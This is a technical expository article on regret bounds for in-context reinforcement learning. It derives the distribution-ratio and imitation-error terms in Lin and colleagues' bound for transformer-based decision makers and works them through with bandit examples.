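# Distribution-ratio and imitation-error terms in regret bounds for in-context reinforcement learning

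## In-context reinforcement learning and the form of its regret bounds

Reinforcement learning is the problem of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A neural network usually solves it by updating its weights as it gains experience. In in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed after training. The network takes a record of its past actions and rewards as input, and its choices improve because the record gets longer. Most work in the area uses a transformer, the kind of sequence-processing network behind large language models.

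Networks that learn from their input history date back to 2016. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "in-context reinforcement learning" in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, where they trained a transformer to predict the actions of an existing learning algorithm. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained one to predict the best action instead. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) put both methods into one framework in *Transformers as Decision Makers* and proved a bound on how much reward such a model can lose. One term in that bound grows quickly with the number of decisions. To rely on the guarantee, one has to know whether the loss can really grow that quickly or whether the term only reflects the method of proof.

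The field has since grown well beyond these papers. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, cover dozens of systems, on tasks from bandits to simulated robots and procedurally generated 3D worlds. Many of these systems train the network directly on reward, without action labels. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes most of this work as small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents whose environment changes while they act. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) replaces action labels with estimates of each action's value. Lin and colleagues' bound covers only supervised methods, in which the model learns to predict labelled actions.

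### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after American slang for a slot machine (*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). A player faces several machines ("arms"), each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and at every step pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward.

Suppose there are two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the reward is 0. Over 100 pulls, a player who knew these probabilities would always pull arm 1 and earn 70 on average. A player who picks at random earns 55 on average, and so has a regret of 15. A player who tries each arm ten times and then settles on arm 1 has a regret of 3, because ten pulls went to the wrong arm. The worst possible player always pulls arm 2 and has a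 regret of 30.

A Markov decision process adds states, so an action affects both the reward and the next state. A low reward now can be worth accepting to reach a better state later. Each task consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. The horizon $T$ is the total number of decisions in a task, so $T = KH$ here, while in a bandit $T$ is the number of pulls. The history $D_{t-1}$ contains the states, actions and rewards the learner has seen before step $t$.

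Regret is the reward of always acting optimally minus the reward the algorithm earned. For a bandit task $M$ in which arm $a$ has mean reward $\mu_M(a)$ and the best arm has mean $\mu_M^*$, the expected regret, averaged over tasks drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$, is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_M^* - \mu_M(a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Good bandit algorithms keep regret over $T$ decisions to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem, so their average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

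### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A frozen network can be called a learning algorithm because ordinary bandit algorithms are frozen in the same sense. For example, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. Between pulls, its code stays the same and only the averages and counts change, both of which are functions of the history. Laskin and colleagues accordingly define an algorithm as any rule that maps a long history to a probability distribution over actions.

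A transformer fits that definition. At the first step it receives an empty history and outputs a distribution over actions. A program samples an action from it, appends the action and its reward to the history, and runs the network again. At the fiftieth pull in the two-armed example, the input holds 49 action-reward pairs, and a suitably trained network will put most of its probability on the arm with the better record.

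The history has to be long enough to show learning. In a navigation task, Laskin and colleagues needed a context of two to four episodes to get a near-optimal learner. What happens inside the network is less clear. Moeini and colleagues report the common hypothesis that the network carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it runs. They also report a simpler hypothesis for early systems, that the network recognises a similar training task and acts as it would there. The regret bounds do not depend on which hypothesis is right, since they compare only the action distributions the network outputs.

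### Supervised pretraining, step by step

In the formulation of Lin and colleagues, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a task $M$ from the distribution $\Lambda$.
2. Run a context algorithm, $\mathrm{Alg}_0$, in that task for $T$ steps and keep the history.
3. For every step $t$, obtain a label $\bar a_t$ from an expert algorithm. Nobody plays the label; the history continues with the action that the context algorithm took.
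4. Repeat for $n$ tasks, then choose the weights $\theta$ that make the labels most likely:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathrm{Alg}_\theta\big(\bar a_t^{\,i} \mid D_{t-1}^{\,i}, s_t^{\,i}\big).$$

5. Deploy the model in a new task with an empty history, and let it act on its own record as described above.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly different step 3. They draw one state per history, label it with its best action, and train the model to predict that label from every prefix of the history. In a bandit the two versions are equivalent, because the best arm is the same at every step.

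The context algorithm generates the histories during training, but the model generates its own at deployment. If the model tends to reach histories that the context algorithm rarely produced, it has to act where it had few labels to learn from. The distribution ratio $R$ in the regret bound measures how much the two distributions of histories differ.

### Three ways to obtain the labels

In algorithm distillation, the label is the action that the context algorithm took, so step 3 requires no extra work. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer this way on UCB histories from a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls. Rewards were mostly under odd-numbered arms in training and mostly under even-numbered arms in testing, but the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB. A comparison model trained only on expert trajectories did much worse, presumably because those trajectories don't show an algorithm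 learning.

A model that accurately imitates a bad learning algorithm will also learn badly, however many histories it is trained on. Laskin and colleagues trained models that learned faster than their source algorithm, but in those experiments they had either saved each parallel worker's history separately or kept only every tenth episode. Learning was therefore already faster in the training histories than in the source algorithm's actual run.

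In decision pretraining (DPT), the label is the optimal action, and almost any algorithm may have produced the history. Pretraining therefore requires knowing the optimal action, which is easy for simulated bandits and harder elsewhere. Lee and colleagues trained on five-armed bandits, with histories in which the frequency of each arm was random. Over 500 pulls in new tasks, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling, although its training had not rewarded exploration. On bandits with a hidden linear structure, a model trained on histories from an algorithm that ignored the structure outperformed that algorithm and came close to one designed to use the structure. In a navigation task, labels from another trained agent worked about as well as optimal ones.

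Lin and colleagues also consider approximate decision pretraining, in which the labeller does not know the task and estimates the optimal action from the whole trajectory, including steps after the one being labelled. In the two-armed example, the labeller waits for all 100 pulls, decides which arm looks better, and uses that arm as the label even for step 3.

This adds an error term to the bound. Ideally, the labeller would draw each label from the posterior distribution of the optimal action (its distribution given the full trajectory). The extra term is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the distribution of the actual labels and this posterior. If the most probable arm has posterior probability 0.95, a labeller who always names it contributes a divergence of $\log(1/0.95)$, about 0.05. The square root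 is about 0.23, which is not small for a term that the bound multiplies by a power of the horizon.

### The reduced expert and Thompson sampling

A labeller who knows the task has information that the model lacks. Two training records can contain identical histories and different labels, because they come from different tasks. The model cannot get both right. The likelihood in step 4 is highest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels among records with the same history. Lin and colleagues call this target the reduced algorithm of the expert, or reduced expert:

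$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E^t(a \mid D_T, M) \,\big|\, D_{t-1}, s_t\big].$$

The average runs over everything the history does not reveal: the task, and the part of the trajectory still to come.

Now suppose half the training tasks are the two-armed bandit above and the other half are its mirror image, with arm 2 the better one. In some records, the context algorithm pulls arm 1 first, which it does with probability $q$, and receives a reward of 1. The original task and its mirror image produce these records in the ratio $\tfrac12 \cdot q \cdot 0.7$ to $\tfrac12 \cdot q \cdot 0.4$, so $q$ cancels. With optimal-action labels, arm 1 is therefore the label in $0.7/1.1$, or 64%, of these records. A perfectly trained model will choose arm 1 with probability 0.64, which is the posterior probability that arm 1 is the better arm.

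The general argument is no longer. For a bandit with optimal-action labels,

$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1}) = \Pr\big(a^*(M) = a \mid D_{t-1}\big),$$

$$\Pr(M \mid D_{t-1}) \propto \Lambda(M)\prod_{s<t}\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_s \mid D_{s-1})\,\Pr\nolimits_M(r_s \mid a_s).$$

The factors for the context algorithm are the same for every task, so they cancel, leaving the ordinary Bayesian posterior with prior $\Lambda$. Thompson sampling is defined as choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal (see, for example, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, 2014). Equivalently, it draws a task from the posterior and plays the best action for that task.

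The cancellation requires that the context algorithm not know the task, a condition that Lee and colleagues call compliance. If the data came from an algorithm that knew the task and pulled the better arm nine times in ten, the same record, arm 1 and a reward of 1, would carry the label "arm 1" about 94% of the time, because the choice of arm would itself be evidence of which arm is better. At deployment the model chooses the arms, so the choices carry no such evidence. When Lee and colleagues pretrained on histories biased towards the optimal arm, the resulting model was qualitatively different and behaved more like a cautious algorithm that avoids poorly tested arms.

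Posterior sampling, the standard method for Markov decision processes, draws one task at the start of an episode and follows that task's optimal policy to the end. A model that draws again at each step can switch policies partway through. To prove that the model is exactly equivalent to posterior sampling, Lee and colleagues also give it the states and actions of the current episode. They regard their original method as an approximation to this version.

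| Scheme | Reduced expert | Distribution ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | The context algorithm itself | Exactly 1 |
| Decision pretraining | Thompson sampling, whichever compliant algorithm produced the histories | Depends on how closely the histories resemble those of Thompson sampling |
| Approximate decision pretraining | Close to Thompson sampling if the estimated labels are close to posterior draws | As for decision pretraining |

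All of this describes the target of training, which a real model only approximates. Lee and colleagues assume a perfect fit in their proof. But Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* that trained models violate conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy, even when their decisions closely track Thompson sampling.

### The form of the bound, and when it is vacuous

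With a perfect fit, the model simply inherits the regret of posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues multiply this by the task ratio $C$, the largest ratio between a task's probability at test time and its probability in pretraining. Lin and colleagues keep the task distribution the same and drop the perfect fit. Their bound starts from a piece of bookkeeping:

$$\text{learner's regret} = \text{reduced expert's regret} + \big(\text{reduced expert's reward} - \text{learner's reward}\big).$$

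The theorem shows that the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus a gap. This gap is a power of the horizon times the square root of the distribution ratio times the imitation error. Part of the imitation error shrinks with more training histories and grows with the size of the model class. The rest, the realizability error, remains no matter how much data is used.

The "expert" in this statement is the reduced expert. In decision pretraining, the labeller always gives the optimal action and would have no regret, but the model lacks the labeller's information. The bound therefore uses the regret of Thompson sampling, which has to explore.

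A regret bound is vacuous if it is no smaller than the largest regret possible. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses the common convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each decision then adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total over $T$ decisions is at most $T$. (Lin and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1, so their maximum is $2T$.) For a bandit with 200 pulls and rewards of 0 or 1, a guarantee that regret stays below 60 rules out a good deal of bad behaviour, but a guarantee of 5,000 is vacuous because regret cannot exceed 200.

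A vacuous bound is still true, and the model may be excellent, but the bound gives no reason to think so. The gap that Lin and colleagues prove grows faster than $T$, so for any fixed set of training data with nonzero imitation error, their bound is vacuous beyond some horizon.

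## Deriving the bound and tracing each power of the horizon

The gap in Lin and colleagues' theorem is the difference in total reward between the trained model and the reduced expert, averaged over tasks from $\Lambda$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

$$\Big|\text{Reward}(\mathrm{Alg}_{\hat\theta})-\text{Reward}(\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E)\Big|\;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

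As before, $T$ is the horizon and $n$ is the number of training tasks. $\delta$ is the accepted probability of drawing an unlucky training set. It appears only inside a logarithm, so choosing a small value increases the bound only slightly. The constant $c$ is the same for every problem.

$R$ is the distribution ratio between the reduced expert and the context algorithm:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\left[\prod_{s=1}^{T}\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_s\mid D_{s-1},s_s)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_s\mid D_{s-1},s_s)}\right]=1+\chi^2.$$

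The average is over tasks and the trajectories the reduced expert produces in them. The ratio is 1 in algorithm distillation, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with $T$.

$\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the model class, which is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class is close to one of them. Two models are close if their log-probabilities differ by at most $1/(nT)^2$ for every action after every possible history.

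The realizability error $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how well the best model in the class could do. Lin and colleagues assume that some model $\theta^*$ satisfies, at every step $t$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(\bar a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_{\theta^*}(\bar a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right]\le\varepsilon_{\text{real}},$$

where the context algorithm produces the history and the expert produces the label $\bar a_t$. The quantity inside the logarithm is one plus the average chi-squared divergence between the two action distributions, so $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is zero if $\theta^*$ matches the reduced expert exactly.

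Lin and colleagues leave $c$ unspecified, but their proof contains enough detail to replace it with numbers. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$T^2\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}+\frac{2\log\mathcal N+4\log(2T/\delta)+4/T}{n}}.$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is twice as large.

### From likelihood to errors on the training histories

Training controls only the likelihood of the labels, so the proof starts there. It first turns likelihood into a distance between action distributions, the squared Hellinger distance:

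$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_a\big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2.$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no actions in common. If the expert pulls arm 1 with probability 0.8 and the model with probability 0.7, the value is about 0.013.

This distance suits maximum likelihood for a simple reason. Take one wrong model and one step, and look at the square root of the model's probability for the label divided by the expert's. Averaged over labels from the expert, this square root is exactly $1-D_H^2/2$. Over $n$ independent tasks the averages multiply, giving roughly $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. With 10,000 tasks and a squared distance of 0.013, that is around $e^{-67}$, so the wrong model has almost no chance of matching the expert's likelihood. A model can survive training only if its squared distance is of order $1/n$, times a logarithm that makes the argument hold for all $\mathcal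 N$ models and all $T$ steps at once. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[D_H^2(\mathrm{Alg}_{\hat\theta},\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E)\big]\le c\,\frac{T\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}+T\varepsilon_{\text{real}}.$$

The factor $T$ arises because the proof treats each step as a separate estimation problem with $n$ labels. The model uses the same weights at every step, so the $nT$ labels together might give a smaller error.

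In the worst case, the sum of squared distances between the learned model and the expert grows linearly with the horizon $T$. Suppose a light is on in one task out of 10,000. Arm 1 always gives reward 1 and arm 2 always gives reward 0 when the light is off, and these rewards swap when it is on. The expert, which also produced the training histories, uses the light to choose the better arm. The class contains two models, one that matches the expert and one that always pulls arm 1. With 10,000 training tasks, there is a 37% chance that the light was never on. Both models then fit the data equally well, and training may return the one that always pulls arm 1. That model disagrees with the expert at every step of the one task in 10,000 where the light is on. Each disagreement has squared distance 2, so for $T=100$ the sum, averaged over tasks, is $100\times 2/10{,}000=0.02$.

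Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the same point about ordinary imitation learning. Even with two candidate policies, longer trajectories do not reduce the average error per step, because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. They also prove a general bound with no horizon factor by measuring the squared distance between whole trajectories instead of adding up steps. In the example, that squared distance is 0.0002 at every horizon.

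That argument requires the product of the label probabilities to equal the probability of the trajectory's actions. This holds in algorithm distillation, where the labels are the actions taken. In decision pretraining on a bandit, all $T$ labels in a record are the same arm, so they contain much less information than $T$ separate draws, and the argument does not carry over directly. An argument that handles one step at a time works in both settings.

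The realizability error also picks up a factor $T$ here, and this factor is harder to attribute to the proof. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies likelihood training when no model in the class matches the expert. In one of its constructions, the best model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert over whole trajectories, but training returns a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2$ times the length of the trajectory, until it reaches a constant. The paper also proves that every objective that sums losses over steps has this problem in the worst case.

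That result does not exactly fit Lin and colleagues' assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the growth disappears if the misfit over whole trajectories is small in chi-squared divergence. $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is also a chi-squared measure, but it measures one step at a time, and small misfits at many steps can add up to a large one over the trajectory. If the closest value in the class to the expert's 0.8 is 0.7, the model is off by at least 0.1 at every step.

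### Moving to the expert's histories

The inequality so far concerns histories that the context algorithm produced. To compare rewards, the proof needs the errors on histories that the reduced expert would produce. It converts one average into the other by giving each history a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\big[g(D_{t-1})\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[W_{t-1}\,g(D_{t-1})\big],\qquad W_{t-1}=\prod_{s<t}\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_s\mid D_{s-1},s_s)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_s\mid D_{s-1},s_s)}.$$

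Here $g$ is any function of the history, such as the model's error after that history. The state and reward probabilities cancel in the weight because both algorithms run on the same task, so only the action probabilities remain.

For example, suppose the context algorithm pulls each of two arms half the time and the expert pulls arm 1 with probability 0.8 at every step. Two pulls of arm 1 in a row have probability 0.25 under the context algorithm and 0.64 under the expert, so this history has weight 0.64/0.25 = 2.56. If the model has an error of 0.1 after this history and none after any other, its average error is 0.025 on the training histories but 0.064 on the expert's.

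This step is an identity, so it does not loosen the bound, but it requires the context algorithm to give positive probability to every action the expert might take. Otherwise the expert can reach histories that are absent from the training data, no weight can represent them, and $R$ is infinite.

### Separating the ratio from the error

The weighted average mixes the ratio and the error, while training says nothing about how they line up. Lin and colleagues pull them apart with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, taking $g$ to be the Hellinger distance $D_H$ at step $t$:

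$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[W_{t-1}D_H\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[W_{t-1}^2\big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[D_H^2\big]}.$$

The square root of $R$ in the theorem comes from the first factor. Over the full horizon, the mean square of the weight under the context algorithm equals the mean weight under the expert, which is the definition of $R$.

In the example with two pulls, the first factor is 1.36 and the second is 0.05, so the bound is 0.068, slightly above the true average of 0.064. If the error of 0.1 instead occurs after two pulls of arm 2, which the expert makes only 4% of the time, the true average falls to 0.004. The bound is still 0.068, because neither factor depends on where the errors occur.

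The inequality is tight when the error is proportional to the weight, meaning that the model is worst on the histories that the expert reaches much more often than the context algorithm. This assumption is pessimistic but not unreasonable, because those histories have few labels relative to their importance. If $R=1$, all weights are 1 and the inequality is tight only when the error is the same after every history. In the light example, the average distance at each step is 0.00014 and the root-mean-square distance is 0.014, so the inequality is loose by a factor of 100 even though the two distributions of histories are identical.

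The proof then simplifies the first factor by using the ratio for all $T$ actions at every step, even though step $t$ depends only on the first $t-1$ actions. This is valid because the mean square of the ratio cannot fall as the history gets longer. Given any history so far, the ratio for the remaining actions averages 1, so its mean square is at least 1.

Replacing the separate per-step ratios with the full ratio loosens the bound only slightly if the two algorithms differ mainly in their first few actions, but more if they differ by the same amount throughout. In the example, the mean square grows by a factor of 1.36 per step, so at $T=20$ the square root of the full ratio is 21.6, while the square roots of the separate ratios average 6.2. At $T=200$, keeping the separate ratios would improve the bound about 33-fold, but the bound would still be too large to be useful because $\sqrt R$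 would exceed $10^{13}$.

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz combines the steps. If $x_t$ is the mean squared distance at step $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{x_t}\le\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t}.$$

This is tight if the model is equally inaccurate at every step, as in the light example. If all the error were at a single step, the right side would be too large by a factor of $\sqrt T$. Combined with the likelihood bound, it gives the theorem's intermediate result:

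$$\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_H\big(\mathrm{Alg}_{\hat\theta},\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E\big)\right]\le c\,T\sqrt R\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

This bounds how far the model's action distributions are from the expert's. At this point in the derivation, the bound grows only linearly with $T$, apart from the growth in $R$ and $\mathcal N$.

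### From wrong actions to lost reward

The last step uses a series of mixed players. Player $j$ follows the reduced expert for the first $j$ steps and the trained model for the rest, so player $T$ is the expert and player 0 is the model. The reward gap between expert and model is the sum of the $T$ gaps between neighbouring players. Players $t$ and $t-1$ differ only in the rule they follow at step $t$, and both follow the expert before that step, which is why the proof needed the errors on the expert's histories.

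With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the action distribution at one step can change the expected total reward by at most $T$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The total variation distance never exceeds the Hellinger distance, so multiplying the intermediate result by $T$ finishes the proof.

Switching from total variation to Hellinger distance loses more when the expert is less random. If the expert pulls arm 1 with probability 0.8 and the model does so with probability 0.7, the two distances are 0.10 and 0.12. But if the expert always pulls arm 1 and the model does so 99% of the time, they are 0.01 and 0.10. Foster and colleagues show that the square root can be avoided when the expert is deterministic, so the gap shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. They also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some random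 experts. The loss therefore matters more for UCB than for Thompson sampling, which chooses its actions at random.

Multiplying by $T$ assumes that a single different action can change the reward for the whole task. Rewards before step $t$ are the same for both players, but excluding them would only halve the bound. Whether the factor of $T$ is needed depends mainly on whether one action can ruin all later rewards.

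Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would encounter. Its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and in some problems the excess is of this order. In these problems, the first mistake takes the policy to situations absent from its training data, where it keeps making mistakes. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=100$, the bound is 1, whereas it would be 0.01 if each mistake added only one unit of loss.

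Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small as $T$ grows. This does not justify replacing one factor of $T$ in Lin and colleagues' bound with $u$, because the two proofs switch between the learner and the expert in opposite orders. In Ross and colleagues' proof, the learner acts first and the expert finishes, so $u$ describes the expert's ability to recover, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own path. The trained model finishes in Lin and colleagues' proof, so the loss depends on whether the model can recover from an unusual action, which a capable expert does not guarantee.

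In a bandit, one odd pull directly adds at most 1 to the regret. Any further regret comes from how the model responds to the altered history. It may treat the pull as one more data point, or it may keep pulling the wrong arm for the rest of the task. The theorem's assumptions do not rule out the second possibility.

### Where the powers of T come from

The bound sums errors over $T$ steps. When $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=0$, the error at each step is up to $\sqrt{R\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)/n}$, and it can add up to $T$ times its size to the regret. The table lists the source of each power of $T$.

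| Factor | Source | When it is tight |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Range of the total reward | One wrong action ruins the rest of the task |
| $\sqrt T$ | Cauchy–Schwarz over steps | The error is equally large at every step |
| $\sqrt T$ | Adding up the likelihood errors of separate steps | Errors occur in rare tasks but continue throughout them |
| $\sqrt R$ | Change of measure, then Cauchy–Schwarz over histories | Errors are proportional to the weights, and the two algorithms differ mainly in their early actions |

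The range of the total reward and the likelihood sum cannot reach their worst cases together. The sum is largest when a task has mistakes at all $T$ steps, but a task can lose at most $T$ in total, so those mistakes cannot each reduce the reward by $T$. Each inequality is therefore tight for some problem, but the full chain can still be far from tight for every problem. Foster and colleagues describe the same situation in the classical analysis of imitation learning, where both steps are tight but likelihood training has a bound with a smaller power of the horizon.

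The light example makes the accumulated loss visible. It has $T=100$, $n=10{,}000$, $R=1$, $\mathcal N=2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=0$, and the last row uses $\delta=0.05$.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual average loss of the wrong model | 0.01 |
| Counting every wrong action as a loss of 100 | 1 |
| Replacing total variation by Hellinger distance | 1.4 |
| Replacing the average distance by the root mean square over histories | 141 |
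| Cauchy–Schwarz over steps | 141 |
| Replacing the true squared distances by the likelihood bound | 588 |

The largest jump in the bound comes from an inequality over histories and contributes no power of $T$, so removing only the extra powers of the horizon would leave this jump in place. It is avoidable here because the expert is deterministic, but with a random expert the $1/\sqrt n$ rate can be necessary.

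### Why the ratio multiplies the error

Since the ratio and the imitation error enter as a product, a large $R$ is harmless if the error on the training histories is small enough, and a moderate error can be disastrous if $R$ is large. For the part of the error that depends on the amount of data, one can rewrite the product as

$$\sqrt R\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n/R}}.$$

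In this part of the bound, $n$ training tasks count as only $n/R$ tasks from the expert's own distribution. A million tasks with $R=1{,}000$ give the same guarantee as a thousand tasks with $R=1$, other things being equal.

Extra data does not reduce the realizability error, so offsetting a larger $R$ requires a model class that contains a better approximation of the expert. Lin and colleagues require an approximation error of $1/(RT^3)$ in their result for Thompson sampling. A larger ratio therefore requires a more accurate network, which may have a larger covering number.

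We cannot compare two datasets by training loss alone, because each loss measures error only on the histories in its own dataset. Changing the context algorithm changes both the distribution ratio and the distribution used to measure the error. A dataset of very uniform histories may be easy to fit and still give a poor guarantee, because the expert would rarely produce such histories.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, later prove a bound with the same $T^2\sqrt R$ term for tasks whose rewards change over time. They conclude that on the order of $T^3\log T$ training histories suffice if the approximation error is at most $T^{-3}$. The cubic power is needed to reduce $T^2/\sqrt n$ to $\sqrt T$. But this requirement omits both $R$ and the covering number, which multiply the error in their theorem, and the network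 in that theorem gets wider as the horizon grows. Their ratio also compares a different pair of algorithms, the trained model and the base algorithm it imitates, so one cannot compute the ratio before training. Comparing two such guarantees therefore requires checking which algorithms each ratio refers to.

### Why the theorem covers any model class

The proof applies to any class of models that output action probabilities, provided the class has a finite covering number and a member close to the reduced expert, and training maximises likelihood. As Lin and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the model being a transformer. A recurrent network or a lookup table would do, as would the two-model class in the light example. The architecture matters only when calculating $\log\mathcal N$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$. *Transformers as Game Players* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended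 the framework to two-player zero-sum games and also proved a general guarantee under a realizability assumption before turning to specific transformers.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best weights in the class, which no one can guarantee for a large network. The proof needs only that the trained model's likelihood is at least as high as that of $\theta^*$. If training falls short of this, the difference in log-likelihood per training task is added to the bound on the summed squared distances. A difference of 0.02 would add as much as the entire error in the light example.

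The bound is also too general to distinguish a transformer from a lookup table with the same covering number and realizability error. If the transformer responds sensibly to histories unlike any in its training data and the lookup table does not, the bound does not reflect that advantage.

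## Calculating the distribution ratio

Lin and colleagues define the distribution ratio for any pair of algorithms (Definition 5 in their paper). For the reduced expert and the context algorithm, it is the weight from the derivation above, taken over all $T$ actions and averaged over the expert's trajectories:

$$W_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)},\qquad R=\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}[W_T].$$

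Both algorithms face the same tasks, so the task, state and reward probabilities cancel. The environment still affects $R$ indirectly, because rewards shape the histories and the expert's probabilities depend on the history. A separate term, the task ratio $C$, measures a change of tasks at deployment.

When $R$ is finite, $W_T$ has mean 1 and mean square $R$ under the context algorithm, so its variance is $R-1$. This variance is the chi-squared divergence, so $R=1+\chi^2$. Hence $R$ is at least 1, with equality only if the two algorithms produce the same distribution of trajectories.

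### The factor for a single step

Suppose that after some history the expert chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the context algorithm chooses it with probability $q(a)$. The expected ratio for this step, averaged over the expert's choice, is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{q(a)}.$$

If the context algorithm picks uniformly among $A$ actions, then $q(a)=1/A$ and the factor is $A\sum_a\pi(a)^2$. With five arms it takes these values:

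| Expert's probabilities for the five arms | Factor for the step |
|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 1 |
| 0.5 for two arms, 0 for the others | 2.5 |
| 0.9 for one arm, 0.025 for each of the others | 4.06 |
| 1 for one arm | 5 |

$R$ doesn't change while the expert gives every action equal probability, as the uniform algorithm does. Once the expert puts all its probability on one action, each further step multiplies $R$ by $A$.

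Uniform histories are realistic, since Chen and colleagues, in their tests of posterior sampling, describe a random policy as one of the ordinary ways to collect histories for decision pretraining. With such data, $R$ grows faster as a good expert learns. An expert that always chose at random would keep $R$ at 1, but its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. There is therefore a tradeoff between the two terms of the regret bound, because settling on the best arm keeps the expert's own regret small but makes its choices less like the uniform histories.

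When the factor varies with the history, one cannot simply multiply average factors. The exact calculation works backwards from the last step. For a bandit, let $V_t(D_t)$ be the expected ratio for all actions after step $t$. Then $V_T=1$, $R=V_0$, and

$$V_{t-1}(D_{t-1})=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{q(a)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_t(D_t)\mid D_{t-1},a_t=a\big].$$

The expectation on the right is over the next reward, given what the history implies about the task.

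In the earlier pair of mirror-image tasks, the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with equal probability at the first pull, so the first factor is 1. A reward of 1, which has probability 0.55, raises the probability of pulling the same arm again to 0.64 and gives a second factor of 1.07. A reward of 0 lowers that probability to 0.33 and gives a factor of 1.11. Averaged over the two possible rewards, $R$ is only 1.09 after two pulls. With more evidence, the probability that Thompson sampling pulls the better arm approaches 1, and the factor approaches 2 per pull.

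A computer can run this calculation for small problems. With rewards of 0 or 1, uniform histories and Thompson sampling, only the win and loss counts for each arm matter. Two arms and 200 pulls give about 70 million combinations, which is manageable. Five arms give more than $10^{16}$, so one has to rely on bounds.

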